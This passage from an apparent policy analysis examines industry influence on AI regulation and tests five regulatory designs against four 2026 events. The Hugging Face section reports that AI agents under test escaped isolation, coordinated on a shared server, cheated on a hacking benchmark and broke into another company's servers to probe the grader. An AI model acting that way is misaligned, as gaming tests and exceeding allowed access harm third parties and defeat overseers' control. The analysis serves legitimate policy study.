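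The numbers need some caution. The experts chose from a list, so a channel's score partly reflects how easily they recognised it. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and public lists, and asked only about harmful influence. Most importantly, interviews record what people believe about influence, and the experts may not know about a lobbyist who changed a bill in a private meeting. The experts also disagreed about what the public interest required, naming 14 different goals for regulation, so they might not have agreed on whether a given law was a case of capture.

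Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of major international AI events for known methods of corporate influence and found 27 patterns. Many resemble the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The list helps readers know what to look for, but it is based only on attempts that journalists noticed.

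### Evidence in public comments

If companies controlled the information regulators receive, the comments agencies invite on proposed rules would be a natural way to do it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., November 2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers removed mass mailings, material such as images, and comments shorter than two pages, which were mostly written by individuals. That left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses.

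The researchers then had a language model find every source that the comments cited. On 101 comments that they had marked by hand, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type. Finally, they compared groups statistically, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented often.

Businesses cited sources less often than any group except individuals. Comments of the same length from government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

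Some organisations relied heavily on their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, about 5 percent of the total, made 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own material. Thirteen were civil society groups and only ten were businesses. But 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry overwhelms regulators with information. That is reasonable, but citations are a poor measure of what makes the companies influential. OpenAI can tell an agency things about its models that no published paper contains, and a citation count would capture almost none of that information.

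The study also doesn't measure whether any comment changed an agency's mind, because few of the 40 proceedings had led to a rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a comment to show a court that they have read it. Other researchers have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do, so some companies' comments may have more effect than the typical comment.

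### Safety research as an argument against rules

In a 2023 submission to the government, OpenAI called the methods for measuring AI risk "nascent", meaning that they were at an early stage. Amodei used the same point in his letter on SB 1047 as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that statements like these form a loop:

1. A company adopts a voluntary policy under which certain test results trigger stronger safeguards, and presents the tests as rigorous.
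2. It tells lawmakers that the science of testing is too young for binding rules.
3. Companies fund research, and work with government testing institutes, to improve the science.
4. The research and the institutes make the voluntary policy look more credible, which reduces the pressure for a law.

Yew and Judge compare this to fighting a wildfire by burning the ground in front of it. They argue that a real safety measure can also keep regulators away, without claiming that the tests are useless or that the companies are lying. They note that Britain's testing institute, which OpenAI and Anthropic have supported, often doesn't publish its results or say whether a company acted on them, so the public gets reassurance it can't check.

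The companies can reasonably reply that a test can be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still be too unreliable to justify a fine of millions of dollars. If they are sincere, they should drop this argument as the tests improve. Amodei's 2024 timetable for firmer rules allowed for that, and Anthropic asked for compulsory testing in its June 2026 framework. So his argument was more for delaying regulation than for doing without it.

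Yew and Judge also give the example of Google, which asked the European Union in 2021 to exclude open-source software from its AI Act. The final law exempts much of it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, later sought similar exceptions in SB 1047. But academics and small developers also benefit from an open-source exemption, so the match between Google's request and the final law doesn't show that Google caused the exemption. The paper relies on public documents, which show what the companies argued but not whether they persuaded anyone.

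### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Lobbying filings show that Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million and Anthropic less than $1 million. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, and much of Meta's has nothing to do with frontier models.

Election spending was soon much larger than these sums. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms.

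| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light-touch federal rules | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Anthropic, Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled in the first reports | 10 of 17 |

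Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns, and that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, also mainly to Republicans. These totals cover the whole election cycle and include giving for purposes beyond AI policy. Meta set up its own super PACs for state races, and The New York Times reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on them. Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together, but he had many aims besides AI.

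Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED coverage cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump won by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most Republicans with AI super PAC money lost. They included some supported by Public First's Republican affiliate, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The national swing to the Democrats probably explains more of these results than AI money does.

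The industry's side won the most closely watched contest between the two networks, a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost in June, so money alone can't have decided the race. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, won seats in November with Public First's help.

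Election results can miss the main effect of such spending. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, says that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate legislators into keeping quiet about AI. Such a threat works best on legislators who are never targeted, and election results would not show the bills they were too nervous to write. But the threat weakened somewhat before the election. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties disliked the industry. Brockman withdrew from a planned $25 million donation in September. After the results, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised technology executives many subpoenas.

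The donations are also evidence of motive. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, while its president, Brockman, helped fund a network that wants the lightest federal rules. Brockman's money is his own, and the two positions overlap because both favour a national standard. Still, a legislator deciding how strict a bill OpenAI will tolerate would be sensible to consider both positions. Anthropic's donation is better evidence of sincerity than a letter would be, because the company paid to elect people who might regulate it more strictly than it has asked.

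### Defeats and divided companies

AI companies do not control AI policy, as their defeats over the past two years show. The Senate rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, and California, New York and Illinois then passed laws that several large companies would like Congress to override. These were only modest defeats, since the companies already did much of what the laws require. The government also switched off two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's.

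Even when a company seems to have gotten what it wanted, it may have had little to do with the result. California accepted about half of Anthropic's ten main demands on SB 1047, but Wiener also had to satisfy other critics and win votes in the Assembly and the governor's signature. At the federal level, the White House had already opposed any new body to write AI rules, so the absence of one from the House bills can't be credited to a company. The House draft of June 2026 required less on testing than OpenAI had offered.

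Companies have also spent much of their effort opposing one another. Anthropic lobbied against the ban on state laws while much of the industry wanted it, and Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides in the midterms. When companies split like this, almost any outcome matches what one of them wanted, so a match alone doesn't show that the company influenced the result. Evidence of influence should therefore be clearest where the companies agree. Since 2023 nearly all of them have wanted special rules only for the largest developers, and the state laws and leading House bills take this approach. But small firms also wanted to be exempt, and legislators had little reason to refuse, so even this match is not clear evidence of influence.

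## Four events under each design

The proposals are easier to judge when applied to events that have already happened. Four recent ones differ widely: an accident during a company's own tests, a government order that may have been an abuse of power, the death of an ordinary user, and the release of a powerful Chinese model that anyone can download. One text stands for each design:

- Licensing agency: the agency Altman described to senators in May 2023.
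- SB 1047 board: the final bill of August 2024.
- Testing without a veto: OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026.
- Private evaluators: the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.
- Court-ordered halt: Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, as the press describes it.

The tables apply each text as if it had been law at the time. None of the texts deals with these events, so every entry is an inference from the text's terms. "Silent" means the text doesn't settle the point, usually leaving it to ordinary law.

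### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all used this server to install software. By late May some had also used it to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed, but the people who dealt with an outage on the server in early July didn't understand what the agents had been doing there. They rebuilt the server, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board on it.

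The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to get the codes by cheating, but they believed an automated grader would check their methods too. METR, a research group that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. The attack didn't help them, because the grader didn't check their methods.

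The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and Hugging Face replied that it already had (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

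An unreleased research model drove the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, copied some private data into a public dataset. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents with AI agents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

| Design | Is the event covered? | Who learns of it | Who can act, and how soon | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
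| Licensing agency | Yes, if building a model needs a licence | Auditors; silent on incident reports | The agency can withdraw the licence; silent on timing | Silent, so Hugging Face would have to sue |
| SB 1047 board | Probably | The state, within 72 hours | The Attorney General, through a court | Hugging Face, unless it sues; OpenAI might also pay a fine |
| Testing without a veto | Not by the tests | Private assessors at their next review, and perhaps the government | Only OpenAI can stop the model | OpenAI, if Hugging Face sues and wins |
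| Private evaluators | Yes | The evaluator that OpenAI hired | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophe looks imminent | Silent, so Hugging Face would have to sue |
| Court-ordered halt | Yes for reporting, probably not for a halt | The Commerce Department | A judge, if a far larger attack is imminent | Silent, so Hugging Face would have to sue |

Harm well below $1 billion would therefore trigger something under most of the designs, but often only a report or a review.

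SB 1047 could also have cost OpenAI money. Its $500 million threshold determined which disasters a developer had to plan for, but the Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation that caused harm, however small. California would still have had to prove a violation, such as OpenAI ignoring its own safety protocol.

The 72-hour deadline would have helped less than it seems to. If the clock started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the state could have heard as late as 23 July, a week after Hugging Face told the public. If it started when the OpenAI team noticed the agents' behaviour in late May, the state would have been told roughly six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs. A reporting law therefore has to specify whose knowledge inside a company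 starts the clock.

A test before release would probably have missed the danger even if OpenAI had planned to sell the research model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. CAISI would normally examine a model in something like that form, one copy at a time, so it would not see hundreds of copies sharing a message board. The attack also began during a test of hacking ability, the kind of test most of these designs would require. The designs give much more guidance on what tests should measure than on how to run them safely.

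METR's investigation shows how much a private evaluator depends on an invitation. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would choose its evaluator but could not refuse it records. Even so, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The Act's first emergency order lasts up to 45 days, so it could run out before anyone knew the cause.

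Anthropic's draft may leave a gap for models that a company uses only internally. The press describes a government power to block "release or deployment", but the ban on action by other agencies also covers development and internal use. If a judge's power is that narrow, no federal official could have ordered OpenAI to shut down its research model. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model's weights itself.

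In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under ordinary state law, mostly over harm to users, and cited the break-in. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### The order against Anthropic

For the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models, the question is whether a design would restrain the government, so the first column of the table changes to reflect that.

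| Design | Does it limit such an order? | Who learns the reasons | Who can act against it, and how soon | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | No, and it adds another way to stop a model | Silent | A court, probably afterwards | Anthropic and its customers |
| SB 1047 board | No, a state can't bind the Commerce Department | Nobody new | Nobody new | Anthropic and its customers |
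| Testing without a veto | Silent on export controls | The public, in part, from test results | A court, afterwards | Anthropic and its customers |
| Private evaluators | Yes, if the stated reason is catastrophic risk | Anthropic, at a quick hearing | The Commerce Secretary, then a court | Anthropic and its customers |
| Court-ordered halt | Yes | A judge, before any halt | The judge, before any halt | The public, if the judge wrongly refuses |

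A licensing agency would have made the suspension easier to defend in court. Federal law normally requires an agency to give a company notice and a chance to correct a problem before withdrawing its licence, but the agency can skip this step when public safety requires it, as the government would have claimed here.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received reasons and a hearing, but its customers could still have lost access to its models for just as long. The models were unavailable for 19 days, and a provisional order can last up to 45 days.

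Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have tested Fable 5 before its release and Anthropic would have published the results. That might have settled whether the weakness was serious, as David Sacks argued, or minor, as Anthropic claimed. But CAISI's director could report to the same Commerce Secretary who signed the letter, so Anthropic might not have trusted the finding.

Anthropic had feared a politically motivated regulator in California under SB 1047. The bill would have required the Attorney General to get a court order to stop a model, but the federal government stopped two models without one.

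### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They accuse the company of selling a defective product, putting profit ahead of children's safety and failing to warn parents, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It attributes the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product in breach of its terms, and says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it.

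The case has moved slowly. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 other suits, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports, and the cases then waited for a trial judge. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In early December a trial date and a ruling on the merits still seemed some way off.

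| Design | Is the event covered? | Who learns of it | Who can act, and how soon | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Possibly, if the threshold includes influence over people | The agency, through tests and audits | The agency; silent on timing | Silent, so the family would have to sue |
| SB 1047 board | No, the harm is too small | Nobody under the bill | Only a court, through a lawsuit | The family, unless it wins |
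| Testing without a veto | Probably not; "severe risk" has no definition | Probably nobody | Only a court, through a lawsuit | The family, unless it wins |
| Private evaluators | No, only catastrophic risk | Nobody under the Act | States, under their laws protecting minors | The family, unless it wins |
| Court-ordered halt | No, the harm is too small and of the wrong kind | Nobody under the draft | Only a court, through a lawsuit | The family, unless it wins |

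Altman's 2023 proposal, the oldest and vaguest, comes closest to covering Adam Raine's death. It gave influence over people as an example of a threshold, and an agency that used that threshold could have tested how ChatGPT responds to a teenager in distress. The later proposals concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so they mostly leave such cases to the courts, even though these are the injuries people are suing over.

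Those courts will have to decide questions that none of the five texts answers, such as whether a chatbot is legally a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT isn't one, in separate suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If judges agree, claims that depend on a defective product would fail, and families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

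The choice of design for private evaluators could matter a great deal to lawsuits like the Raine family's. The FRONTIER Act leaves them alone, but Ball's certification scheme would protect certified developers from claims over customers' misuse. OpenAI's main defence against the Raines is "misuse". If a court accepted that description and applied Ball's protection to harm that a user does to himself, the parents could lose their claim before the court heard evidence about how ChatGPT had behaved.

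State attorneys general can act without waiting for private suits. On 17 November Oregon sued OpenAI for at least $2 billion and cited Adam Raine's death, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). Oregon's evidence includes tests by Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families. In more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the teenage version of ChatGPT offered no help a quarter of the time. This useful outside evaluation came from an examiner that the FRONTIER Act would not have required OpenAI to hire.

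### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 27 July it published the full weights, which anyone can download, modify and run (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, and they published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) four days before the weights came out.

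The test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for the leading American models, and it never gained full control of a target, which the American models did in 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards refused none of this work. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the versions of those models on sale would have been harder to misuse.

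| Design | Is the event covered? | Who learns of it | Who can act, and how soon | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Yes on paper, above the threshold | The agency, if Moonshot applies | The agency before release, nobody afterwards | Anyone attacked with the model |
| SB 1047 board | Only if training cost over $100 million | The state, if Moonshot reports to it | The Attorney General, with little hold over a Beijing firm | Anyone attacked with the model |
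| Testing without a veto | Silent on foreign developers | CAISI, which tested it anyway | Nobody can block it | Anyone attacked with the model |
| Private evaluators | Only if Moonshot is large enough | An evaluator, if Moonshot hires one | The Commerce Secretary, but not over copies abroad | Anyone attacked with the model |
| Court-ordered halt | Only if Moonshot is large enough | The Commerce Department, if an evaluator warns it | A judge, but not over copies abroad | Anyone attacked with the model |

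Testing without a veto worked about as well here as any stronger design could have. Moonshot had no legal duty to submit the model in the United States, but officials still published a useful warning before the weights were released. After that, no licence, fine or court order could have recalled the copies.

Spending thresholds are a weakness of the designs that use them. A developer that builds a strong model cheaply can fall outside the FRONTIER Act altogether, whether it is in China or the United States. A small American start-up could publish the weights of a model as capable as Kimi K3 without hiring an auditor. A licence tied to capability would cover that start-up, but it would also create the barrier to newcomers that critics of licensing complain about.

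Microsoft's 2023 plan to license data centres may offer the most practical control over a foreign model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far too much for an ordinary computer, so most American users would need a data centre to run it. A regulator could order licensed data centres to stop running it. Foreign data centres could still run it, including for customers planning attacks on American companies.

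Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from halting models. If that ban covers every model, and not only those of the companies the draft regulates, officials could not use trade or security powers to stop American companies from offering Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and the press accounts don't make clear how far the ban reaches.

American companies have both commercial and safety reasons to want foreign open models restricted. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, who now leads strategic futures at OpenAI, called a world dominated by such models "a dystopian hellscape". David Sacks drew the opposite lesson for American policy, blaming Kimi K3's success partly on calls for government approval of AI models, according to Eastland and Cook. His argument is strongest against a licence that binds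 American companies but not Moonshot. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced a stronger successor to Kimi K3 in October and promised to release its weights on 4 November.

A ban on open models would also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off.
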